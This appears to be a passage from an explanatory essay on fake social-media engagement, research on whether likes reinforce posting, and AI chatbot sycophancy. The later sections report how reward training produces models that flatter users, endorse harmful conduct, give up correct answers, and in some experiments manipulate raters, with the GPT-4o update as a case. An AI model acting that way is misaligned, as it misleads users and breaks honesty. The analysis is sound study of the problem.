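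Onlookers can also break the loop by noticing the fakes. TruHeight, an American company that sold supplements supposed to make children taller, bought more than 150 fake profiles that used AI chatbots to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Other users were flagging the profiles as bots. *Ad or Not*, by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, quotes an email in which one of the founders complained to a contractor that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people".

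The founder's complaint may become rarer. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts and contributed to the NATO report, found that older bots mostly interacted with one another, while newer ones use AI to write short comments that fit the conversation under a popular post. These are harder to spot, and not many are needed.

A buyer who is found out can end up worse off than before. Under the odds rule, a like that anyone can buy for a quarter of a cent is already weak evidence of esteem. Proof that it was bought makes it worthless, and may count against the buyer, since people with plenty of real admirers have less reason to pay for fake ones. After the Devumi story, the Chicago Sun-Times stopped publishing its film critic while it looked into his purchases. He came back, but had to start a new Twitter account.

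### The law in 2026

The main US law is the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024. Most of it concerns reviews, but one section bans buying and selling "fake indicators of social media influence". These include followers, likes or views from bots, hijacked accounts, accounts for people who don't exist, and accounts that use a real person's details without consent. The definition also covers any other indicator that doesn't reflect a real person's or organisation's activities or opinions.

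Buyers break the rule only if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if the purchase materially misrepresents their influence for a commercial purpose. The FTC added the knowledge requirement after retailers objected that a business could buy or sell fake indicators unknowingly. It agreed that someone might pay for a promotional campaign and receive only fake followers because the seller lied. Sellers face the same knowledge requirement, but their customers need only be able to use the indicators to mislead people commercially. The FTC reasoned that a business selling fake followers could not reasonably assume that none of its customers would use them this way.

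The commercial test leaves out anyone who buys followers only for private satisfaction. The rule also handles engagement with no real person behind it better than insincere engagement from real people. A consumer group asked the FTC to cover paid engagement from real accounts unless the buyer discloses the payment. The FTC declined because it did not think such engagement was always deceptive. Someone who pays real people to click "like" may therefore escape the rule, though a lawyer could argue that its catch-all provision applies.

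The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Enforcement started slowly. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted only one earlier case under the rule. That case, against Growth Cave, involved testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company.

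The TruHeight case is the closest to fake engagement. In April 2026 the FTC charged the company with breaking the rule and the older law on deceptive practices. Besides the bot comments, it alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews and that the company had given customers free or discounted products in return for more. TruHeight and its two owners agreed to a $4 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because they could not pay it, and the commission later made the order final. The bots were a small part of the case, which was mainly about the reviews and the claim that the supplements worked.

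The next case was also about reviews. In May 2026 the government sued Premium Home Service and asked for civil penalties under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Fake reviews may be easier to pursue because the company that benefits is usually in the United States and investigators can read the false statements. A seller of followers, by contrast, may be in another country and take payment in cryptocurrency.

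Some governments have targeted the supply of accounts instead. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, which are racks of SIM cards that receive verification codes. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others. By September 2025 vendors had stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors in Russia kept selling verifications for other countries.

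## Whether like counts act as rewards

People who buy likes mostly want to impress onlookers, but a like also reaches the person who wrote the post. According to a popular view, likes affect that person much as food affects a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that releases food when pressed. Rats press more often when pressing brings more food, and people supposedly post more often when their posts get more likes. Psychologists use the term "reinforcer" for anything that strengthens the behaviour it follows.

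Whether likes are reinforcers is a question about behaviour, which researchers can study with little more than like counts and post times. The popular view usually adds that likes release dopamine and that people become addicted to them. Those claims need different evidence, and there is much less of it.

### How long to wait before posting again

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people. About half had entered a photography contest on Instagram in 2014. Because some Instagram users post for money or have fake likes, the team added members of three discussion forums, on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Members of these forums have less financial reason to post pictures.

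The study is about how long people wait between posts. Its model comes from work by the neuroscientist Yael Niv on rodents that can press a lever whenever they choose, as the blog post *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* explains. The animal has to weigh the effort of pressing again quickly against the food it misses by waiting.

In a simple version for social media, someone waits *t* days between posts. Rushing is tiring, so the effort is *C* ÷ *t*, which gets smaller as the wait gets longer. Waiting also means missing *R* × *t* likes, where *R* is the usual rate at which posting earns likes.

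total cost = *C* ÷ *t* + *R* × *t*

Waiting slightly longer saves effort at a rate of *C* ÷ *t*² and loses likes at a rate of *R*. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives:

best wait = √(*C* ÷ *R*)

If *C* is 16 and *R* is 1, the best wait is 4 days. Now suppose the person's posts become more popular and *R* rises to 4. Posting every 4 days would then mean 4 in effort and 16 in missed likes, a total of 20. The best wait is now 2 days, half as long as before, with 8 in effort and 8 in missed likes, a total of 16.

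The model in the paper uses the same two costs, but it doesn't assume that anybody works out the best wait. The simulated user learns it by trial and error, starting from how each post turned out:

surprise = likes received − *C* ÷ *t* − *R* × *t*

If the user waited longer than last time, a negative surprise shortens the next planned wait and a positive one lengthens it further. The surprise also changes *R*, the user's running estimate of the average net reward. A further term shortens the wait whenever *R* is high, without any learning about timing. Actual waits vary randomly around the planned wait, so the simulated user drifts towards the best wait but may never settle on it.

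### How well the model fits

The learning model explained the timing of posts better than a constant average pace did for about 70% of the Instagram users, and it also did better on all three forums. Instagram users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. The differences on the forums were 8%, 16% and 18%.

The square-root formula predicts that a 1% rise in *R* should shorten the wait by about 0.5%. Lindström and colleagues estimated 0.34% for Instagram and between 0.18% and 0.41% for the forums. People seem to respond in the predicted direction, but somewhat less than the formula implies. The comparison is loose because nobody can observe *R*, so the researchers had to infer it for each user.

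A model that assumes a constant pace is also easy to outperform. The team tried several other models, including one based on how animals forage, but none in which people simply keep up their recent habits. People differed a lot. The researchers sorted users into four groups, and in one group likes made so little difference that the constant-pace model was clearly better. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to get less out of each additional like.

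These data can't show that the likes caused the posting, so the team ran an experiment in which 176 people spent 25 minutes on a mock social media site, where they could post memes as often as they wanted. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the researchers varied which came first. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes, though the uncertainty range is about 2% to 20%.

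The participants thought the likes came from other people on the site, but a computer had picked the numbers at random. The likes still changed how fast people posted. Evidently this effect didn't require real approval, at least over 25 minutes and among people who believed the approval was real.

### Brain scans, dopamine and addiction

Before these studies of behaviour, researchers had looked for the effect of likes in the brain. The nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain, responds to rewards such as food and money. In 2013 Dar Meshi and colleagues reported that people whose nucleus accumbens reacted more strongly to praise of themselves than to praise of others tended to use Facebook more intensively. In 2016 Lauren Sherman and colleagues showed teenagers in a brain scanner their own photographs with made-up like counts. The nucleus accumbens was among the regions that became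 more active when a photograph appeared to have many likes.

Lindström and colleagues cite such findings as a sign that the brain handles likes much as it handles other rewards, which is a fair reading. Newspapers have gone further, with headlines such as "How digital media turned us all into dopamine addicts".

The scanners in these studies measured blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds when brain cells in a region work harder. They didn't measure which chemicals the cells were using. *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters especially in the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine there helps to drive wanting, the readiness to work for a reward. Liking, the pleasure of getting it, depends mainly on opioids and cannabis-like chemicals that the brain makes itself, and these act partly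 in the same region. Activity on a scan could therefore reflect wanting, liking or both. Positron emission tomography can measure brain chemistry more directly.

Even a direct measurement of dopamine would not show addiction. The region responds to a good meal too, and most people who enjoy meals are not addicted to them. According to one leading theory, addiction differs in that wanting grows while pleasure stays the same or fades. Another sign of addiction is that people keep seeking the reward even after it has lost its value.

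Gunschera and colleagues looked for these signs in two experiments on TikTok. In the first, 95 people repeatedly chose whether to make an effort in return for time on TikTok or on Netflix. They were about equally willing to work for either, although they enjoyed TikTok less. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. Those who felt addicted were not clearly more willing to work for it. The researchers then removed TikTok's colour and sound. People enjoyed it much less but worked about as hard for it as before. Those who felt addicted showed this pattern no more than the others, which suggests that it is not a sign of addiction.

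Some of these results are only weak evidence of no difference, and the reward was time watching videos, not likes. The results don't rule out that some people become addicted to likes, but they make it risky to assume that someone who feels hooked on an app is going through the same process as someone hooked on a drug.

### The habit objection

People may also keep posting out of habit, even when likes no longer motivate them much. Anderson and Wood (2021) argue in a review that cues in people's surroundings come to trigger social media use automatically. This can keep people on a site even when they want to use it less or leave. Likes might still have mattered at the start, since habits usually form around something rewarding. But after enough repetitions, holding a phone on the bus may be enough to trigger the habit.

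A team based mainly in Cambridge put this to the test. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. Some of the models assumed a constant or slowly changing pace, some assumed reward learning, and one assumed pure habit, in which people keep to their recent pace whatever likes they get. The most successful models combined the last two, roughly like this:

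planned wait ≈ *w* × (wait suggested by habit) + (1 − *w*) × (wait suggested by recent likes)

A person with *w* near 1 acts almost entirely out of habit, and one with *w* near 0 follows the likes. The team first explored data from 1,138 of the users, then registered its analysis plan before repeating the work on the other 1,558. A mixed model fitted best both times, and it also fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues.

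The researchers then checked whether habit alone could have produced the data. In their simulations, purely habitual users did not speed up their posting after a post did better than expected, but real users did slightly. This effect was larger in real users than in simulated users who followed the winning model, so that model may underestimate the effect of likes.

The people who posted most often were also the most habitual by this measure. The timing of their posts depended less on likes than other people's did, even though posting so often might make them seem the most driven by likes.

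The model's definition of habit is loose, however, because it covers anyone whose waits resemble their earlier waits. A press officer who tweets every weekday morning for work would get a high *w*, and so would someone who opens Twitter without thinking. Turner and colleagues point out that earlier research linked this kind of persistence to people's reports of their own habits, but the time stamps alone don't show whether the behavior is routine or compulsive.

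Likes might do little on Twitter because most people hardly get any. The typical user in this study averaged about one like per post, and a reward that rarely changes gives people little to learn from.

### Seventeen million tweets

Niv, whose work on rodents supplied the original model, later took part in a much larger study of likes. In July 2026, Mirea, Chen and colleagues published *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, which examined more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users. They wanted to know whether people posted more the day after their posts received more likes than usual.

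People who post a lot on Monday tend to post a lot on Tuesday, however many likes they get. The researchers therefore controlled for the previous day's posting and compared each person only with themselves. The results differed between the three samples.

| Sample | Users | Effect of likes on next-day posting | Added effect linked to depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts collected from Twitter | 6,046 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
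| People who answered adverts on Twitter | 601 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| People recruited mostly through a crowdwork site | 1,089 | −0.017 | 0.008 |

A standard deviation measures how much something normally varies. In the first sample, a day with likes one standard deviation above normal predicted a rise in posting of only 0.03 standard deviations the next day. In the second sample, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the third, people posted slightly less after a day with more likes.

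Mirea and colleagues suggest that the third group may have received too few likes for them to matter. Across their data, likes did more to encourage posting among people who usually got plenty of them. Some users may also hold back after a successful post because a new one would compete with it for attention.

The results are weaker than those of Lindström and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. The earlier team measured how long people waited before posting another picture, often on a platform designed for admiring pictures. The later team counted everything people did on Twitter in a day, including replies and retweets. Someone arguing with a stranger about football may well tweet forty times without caring about likes. Likes may therefore reinforce posts meant to be admired and have little influence on the rest, though neither study compared the two kinds of post directly.

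### Depression and age

The Twitter study tested whether likes affect depressed people differently. In all three samples, likes had a more positive effect on posting among people with more signs of depression. This was surprising because depressed people usually respond less than others to rewards in laboratory tasks. Those rewards were often small sums of money, and people with depression may care more about signs of support from other people. They may also get less support offline and use social media to compensate.

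The finding was in the same direction across samples, but its statistical significance depended on how the researchers measured depression and grouped the answers. In the first sample, they identified depression from tweets in which people mentioned a diagnosis. In the second, people rated how often they had felt depressed on a five-point scale, and the link was significant only when the researchers split the answers into high and low. In the third, the researchers found a link using an established questionnaire, but it was not significant when they used physicians' diagnoses instead. Retweets showed a similar pattern in only one sample.

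A "more positive" effect also isn't always a positive one. Going by the figures for the third sample, the slight discouragement that likes usually caused would have almost disappeared for someone whose depression score was two standard deviations above average.

The study also doesn't show whether depression makes people more responsive to likes or caring a lot about likes makes people depressed. *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, an editorial by Huys and Orben published with the study, mentions a 2026 preprint by Davidson and colleagues, including Orben, that followed people over time. In the preprint, greater sensitivity to likes predicted later declines in mental health, but poor mental health did not predict greater sensitivity. Yet Huys and Orben also take the timing in the Twitter data as a hint that depression came first. That hint seems weak, since Mirea and colleagues say they don't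 know when anyone's symptoms began.

Turner and colleagues found no link between well-being and how much people relied on likes or habit. But they measured well-being with a happiness questionnaire, and its scores are only moderately related to negative feelings.

Age may matter too. In the Cambridge data, younger users followed likes more and older users followed habit more. Mirea and colleagues cite separate research in which adolescents learned faster from likes. These findings fit the common worry that teenagers are especially sensitive to social approval, but age accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in *w* on Twitter, so it barely predicts how much a user responds to likes. Women also followed likes slightly more than men, though that result only just passed the test the researchers had chosen.

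### Experiments with real approval

Apart from the meme experiment, all these studies of behaviour rely on uncontrolled changes in likes. An election brings likes to people who tweet about politics and also gives them more to tweet about. In a statistical model, the extra tweets could easily look like a result of the extra likes.

A randomized experiment would solve this, but a platform can't order its users to like a post. Researchers have sometimes handed out artificial votes, comments or awards instead. They can also choose people at random and make others more likely to respond to them, so that any extra approval is real.

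Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs*, ran an experiment on Facebook that encouraged people's friends to give them feedback. Those who received a little more feedback were more likely to go on posting and gave more feedback to others. The researchers call the effects substantial. They also found that non-experimental data would have led them to overstate some effects and understate others. This is a good reason to be cautious about the Instagram and Twitter studies, whatever their results.

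*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports the largest experiment, with about 4.9 million Twitter users. Twitter's ranking software scored each post by how likely a reader was to respond to it. For two weeks in September 2021, the researchers multiplied this score by 16 for posts from a random third of the users, who were not told. More people saw their posts, and they received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the rest. The researchers thought it unacceptable to show people false numbers.

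Over the following two weeks, the boosted users spent about six minutes (1%) more on Twitter than the others, who averaged nearly ten hours. That is an average of less than a second for each of the roughly 456 extra responses.

But the boost behind this average was uneven. The median user received eight responses in both groups, so nearly all the extra ones went to a minority of popular accounts. A simple division therefore mostly reflects the small effect of one more like on somebody who already gets thousands. The researchers used machine learning to estimate the effect separately for different kinds of user, then averaged over users, and found that one extra response added about 8.4 seconds.

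The two figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 8.4 seconds by the 456 extra responses. If each of those responses had added 8.4 seconds, the boosted users would have spent more than an hour longer on Twitter. The 8.4 seconds is an estimate for one more response to an ordinary user, averaged over people who differ enormously. For most, the time spent barely changed, and for more than a quarter the estimate was below zero. For the most responsive 1%, a single response added more than two minutes.

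These responsive users tended to have older accounts and to use Twitter less regularly. This fits the habit account fairly well, because a like can make little difference to someone who opens the app every day anyway. They also had somewhat more followers than other users (a median of 127, compared with 98). That is harder to reconcile with the Instagram finding that people with many followers value each like less, although the difference is small and the Instagram accounts may have been much larger.

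People spent part of the extra time posting. On average, they wrote one more tweet for every 24 responses they received. They also gave others about one more response for every ten they received, so approval spread a little from person to person.

The experiment counts likes, retweets and replies together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of likes, and a thoughtful reply may well encourage someone more than a like does. The boost may also have brought people new followers, who could have given them a separate reason to post. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no sign that this distorted their results but say they can't completely rule it out.

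### Hiding the count

If like counts strongly influence people, removing them should make a noticeable difference. In May 2021, Facebook (2021) announced that Instagram users could hide the like counts on other people's posts, their own, or both, and that the same options would soon come to Facebook. It suggested this would let people focus on the photos and videos instead of the numbers.

Instagram had tested hiding like counts beforehand and found no particular effect on well-being, according to the artist Ben Grosser in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*. He thinks the test was almost designed to find nothing, partly because it left every other number in the app in place, so people could still judge their popularity by their follower counts. He also notes that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a break-up as an example of when someone might want to hide the counts,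 which is an odd suggestion to make to vulnerable people if hiding them makes no difference.

Grosser's criticism seems reasonable, but a better test of the same feature would still provide little evidence about whether likes reinforce posting. People who hide the counts on their own posts can still find out how many likes they got, but others can't see the number. This mainly removes the public display, which matters for status and for impressing onlookers, and leaves the private reward more or less intact. Hiding the counts on other people's posts removes a standard of comparison, which might make a person's own likes feel better or worse. To test the reward itself, a platform would have to stop telling people how many likes their own posts had received.

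### What "likes are rewarding" can mean

The most modest version of the claim is that likes lead people to post more or spend longer on a platform. The experiments support this for some people, with effects that are usually small, but it is not true of everyone.

Likes also carry information, so they may change behaviour without acting as rewards. A gardener whose photograph gets forty likes learns that people are online and interested in dahlias, and may post another because it seems worth the trouble. She could do this without getting any pleasure from the likes. The meme experiment leaves less room for this explanation, because its participants had no business to build and no followers to keep. But they too may have taken the likes as a sign that the others wanted more memes.

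The brain scans and the behaviour both fit the idea that likes set off a reward signal. But neither shows whether the signal responds to the like count itself or to the belief that people enjoyed a photograph.

None of these studies can show whether people were responding to the count itself or to the belief that an audience liked their posts, because participants generally believed that their likes came from other people. Lindström and colleagues could have tested this by adding a group who saw the same numbers but knew that a computer had picked them. If that group had also posted faster when the numbers were high, the count itself would have been at least partly responsible. If they had ignored the numbers, that would have suggested that the belief in an audience was what mattered.

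## Chatbots that flatter their users

Unlike the people in the studies of likes, chatbot users usually know that no human is reading their messages or writing the replies. The replies can still be full of praise, and they refer to what the user has just written, which a like does not. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with its users or praises them more than they deserve. Most developers say they don't want it, but the usual way of training chatbots tends to produce it.

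### How flattery gets into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, software scores them, and each round of training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly.

Many of the scores come indirectly from people. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Since they can't compare millions of answers, developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. It gives every answer a score, usually on the assumption that:

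P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user and raters pick that one 55% of the time. The agreeable answer then gets about 0.2 points more. This is a mild bias, but training can turn it into a strong habit. In a common version of the method, the developers also set a penalty, of strength *β*, for drifting away from the original model. If training works perfectly, the result is:

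odds of the agreeable answer after training = odds before × e^(score gap ÷ *β*)

If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold. A model that gave the agreeable answer half the time would now give it 88% of the time, even though raters only slightly preferred it. These numbers are invented, and real training stops well short of the ideal, but a model can evidently become a flatterer even if its raters aren't vain.

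Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, finding it in all five AI assistants they tested. For example, the assistants praised a piece of writing more if the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. In data that developers had used to train such models, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

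Ratings are probably only one cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in a model before reinforcement learning began, which is unsurprising because the text models learn from contains plenty of polite agreement.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see there was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

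OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how such a change can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count for a quarter as much as the main signal, the frank answer wins by 0.925 to 0.825. If they count for three quarters as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.275 to 1.175. Developers can therefore reward flattery without meaning to, by giving a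 little too much weight to a signal that favours it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have some value. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user can rate a response before finding out whether its advice was any good. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

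It is hard to tell how much the thumbs buttons contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious test.

OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. The update did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same sort of approval that had helped cause it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy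 before future releases.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval. The chatbot praises users, they respond with thumbs-up clicks, and later training rewards the model for those clicks. The clicks often express real satisfaction, even though the praise may be counterfeit. Some experiments have produced models that manipulate their raters more deliberately.

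### Measuring sycophancy

A model that agrees with its users 90% of the time isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the users may be right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need a baseline to compare the agreement rate with.

One way is to change only what the user says about himself. A tester can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's:

sycophancy = (rate of praise for "my essay") − (rate of praise for "a stranger's essay")

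The essay is identical, so any difference must come from the model's response to the user. Sharma and colleagues used tests of this kind, which work best for judgements that shouldn't depend on who is asking. They are less useful for personal advice, where the user's identity can matter.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared models with people instead. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, a total of 11,587 requests for advice and statements about what somebody had done or planned to do. Another language model judged whether each reply affirmed the person's conduct, and the team calculated:

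endorsement rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

The main result was that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the chart for these requests labels each model with its difference from 39%. An average difference of 48 percentage points would mean the models endorsed it about 87% of the time, whereas a 48% relative increase would mean about 58%.

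The team also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The forum's members have biases and may sometimes be wrong, but they would have to be wrong remarkably often to explain this result.

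The last group of 6,560 statements described harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature on a document. The endorsement rate was 47%, but that rate excludes replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 1,432 replies seem to have counted, or about 22%. That would mean the model openly endorsed about one harmful action in ten, which is still bad but much lower than 47%. Some of the excluded replies may also have encouraged users, since the team found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

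These were models of the GPT-4o generation, which developers have since replaced. More recent figures come mainly from the developers. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a study in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

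The 9% can't be compared directly with the 51% on Reddit posts. In all of the Reddit posts the user was probably wrong, while many people who ask Claude for guidance have done nothing objectionable that it could wrongly excuse. The figure for relationships is more worrying, because the Reddit posts are also about relationships.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Developers could easily eliminate flattery by making a model disapprove of everything, so a low sycophancy score means little unless somebody also checks for undeserved criticism. The evidence here suggests that sycophancy has become less common in at least one family of models but has not gone away.

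### What flattery does to the user

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma based on a Reddit post whose author the forum had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, people rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

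| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, the most realistic test, flattery made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than people in the non-sycophantic group. The effects were smaller than in the imagined dilemmas, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels.

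People also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. In the non-sycophantic group, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group. This analysis was exploratory, but it is useful because it records what people did rather than a rating. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the difference.

Users nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. In the first and third experiments, their trust in the model's competence and honesty was also 6 to 9% higher. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, flattery had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective.

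The odds rule for applause shows why this trust is misplaced. Suppose a chatbot sides with 90% of users who are in the right and 51% of those who are in the wrong. Its support should then multiply a user's odds of being right by about 1.8. If a friend sides with 90% of those in the right but only 20% of those in the wrong, the friend's support should multiply the odds by 4.5. The chatbot's support is still some evidence, but a user who gives it the same weight as the friend's will become far too confident.

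The experiments had no neutral group, however. People heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from criticism making people humbler. The researchers left out a neutral group because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results still show that it matters which kind of chatbot people consult, but they don't show how much worse off flattered people are than those who consult nobody. The experiments also covered only a single session, and someone who feels righteous right afterwards may still apologise days later.

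In the second experiment, everyone read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some people that a human had written them. People who believed this rated the replies as better and trusted the writer more. The human label raised their trust in the writer's integrity by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.7 for flattery. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how much flattery changed people's view of their own behaviour, so knowing that the support came from a machine didn't noticeably protect them.

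People in these experiments may have treated the chatbot's reply as advice rather than approval. A person can accept a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel, as she would a calculator's answer, without thinking that it admires her. The experiments measured beliefs, intentions and trust, but not whether people felt liked, so they don't establish that approval works even without an approving mind.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it keeps them coming back. They seem right about the pressure on developers but too pessimistic about how developers will respond. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Anthropic now publishes sycophancy results. Developers are more likely to remove obvious flattery, which annoys people and embarrasses the company, than the milder kind that users mistake for fairness.

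### Products built to be warm

General assistants become flattering mostly by accident, but companion apps sell warmth. Replika, one of the best known, lets users create an artificial friend or partner and has advertised it as "always on your side", which a human friend can't honestly promise.

A chatbot can be warm without giving false praise, but the two may be hard to separate. When Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to sound warmer, the models made more factual errors and agreed with users' false beliefs more often, particularly when users said they were sad. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, a warm style didn't make flattery any more persuasive. Training a model to sound warm may also change the content of its answers.

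SocialAI, an app that the developer Michael Sayman released in 2024, offers approval from a crowd of bots. It looks like an ordinary social network, but the user is the only human on it. The bots reply to every post, and users choose what kinds of followers they want, including fans, supporters, sceptics and trolls. Sayman presented it as a place where people could feel heard and get feedback.

The replies on SocialAI are much like the ones that TruHeight bought for its Facebook page, but they deceive nobody, because there are no onlookers and the app tells users that the followers are AI. If someone posts good news there and enjoys the congratulations, the enjoyment can't come from impressing other people or from believing that thousands of people are pleased. That makes the app a useful test of whether approval cues are rewarding by themselves, but people's use of it doesn't settle the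 question. Some were probably curious, and someone who picks sceptics as followers may want help with an argument more than applause.

### Who uses companions, and whether they are lonely

Many young people now use AI for company. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Most users didn't seem infatuated. In most countries, they rated the quality of the relationship as medium more often than high or low, though nearly half of Australian users rated it high, compared with 12% of Polish users. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

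Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this could be because lonely people are more likely to try a companion, even if companions have no effect on loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them try a companion, as do a quarter of the other 700. That makes 325 users, close to the one-third in the survey. Of these users, 150 (46%) are lonely, compared with 150 (22%) of the 675 non-users. Users are therefore about twice as likely to be lonely, although the companions made no one lonelier.

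Something else could also cause both loneliness and the use of AI for company. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company, and those who often talked to strangers or online-only friends were lonelier. Another report on the survey, Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), lists family finances, safety at home and close relationships as most strongly linked to how young people rated their lives. A teenager who is unhappy at home might well be lonely and talk to a chatbot at night. The researchers warned that their findings couldn't show which explanation was right.

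In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had nearly a thousand people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation, like Gallup's.

### Comfort, practice and the case for companions

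Some of the evidence that AI companions help is experimental. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who used a companion over a week also felt less lonely after their conversations. The benefit seemed to come largely from feeling heard.

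That is a real benefit, at least in the short term. The effect over months or years is less clear. Someone who feels better after a conversation with a chatbot might become lonelier later if it replaces a phone call to a friend, or less lonely if feeling better makes them more willing to go out.

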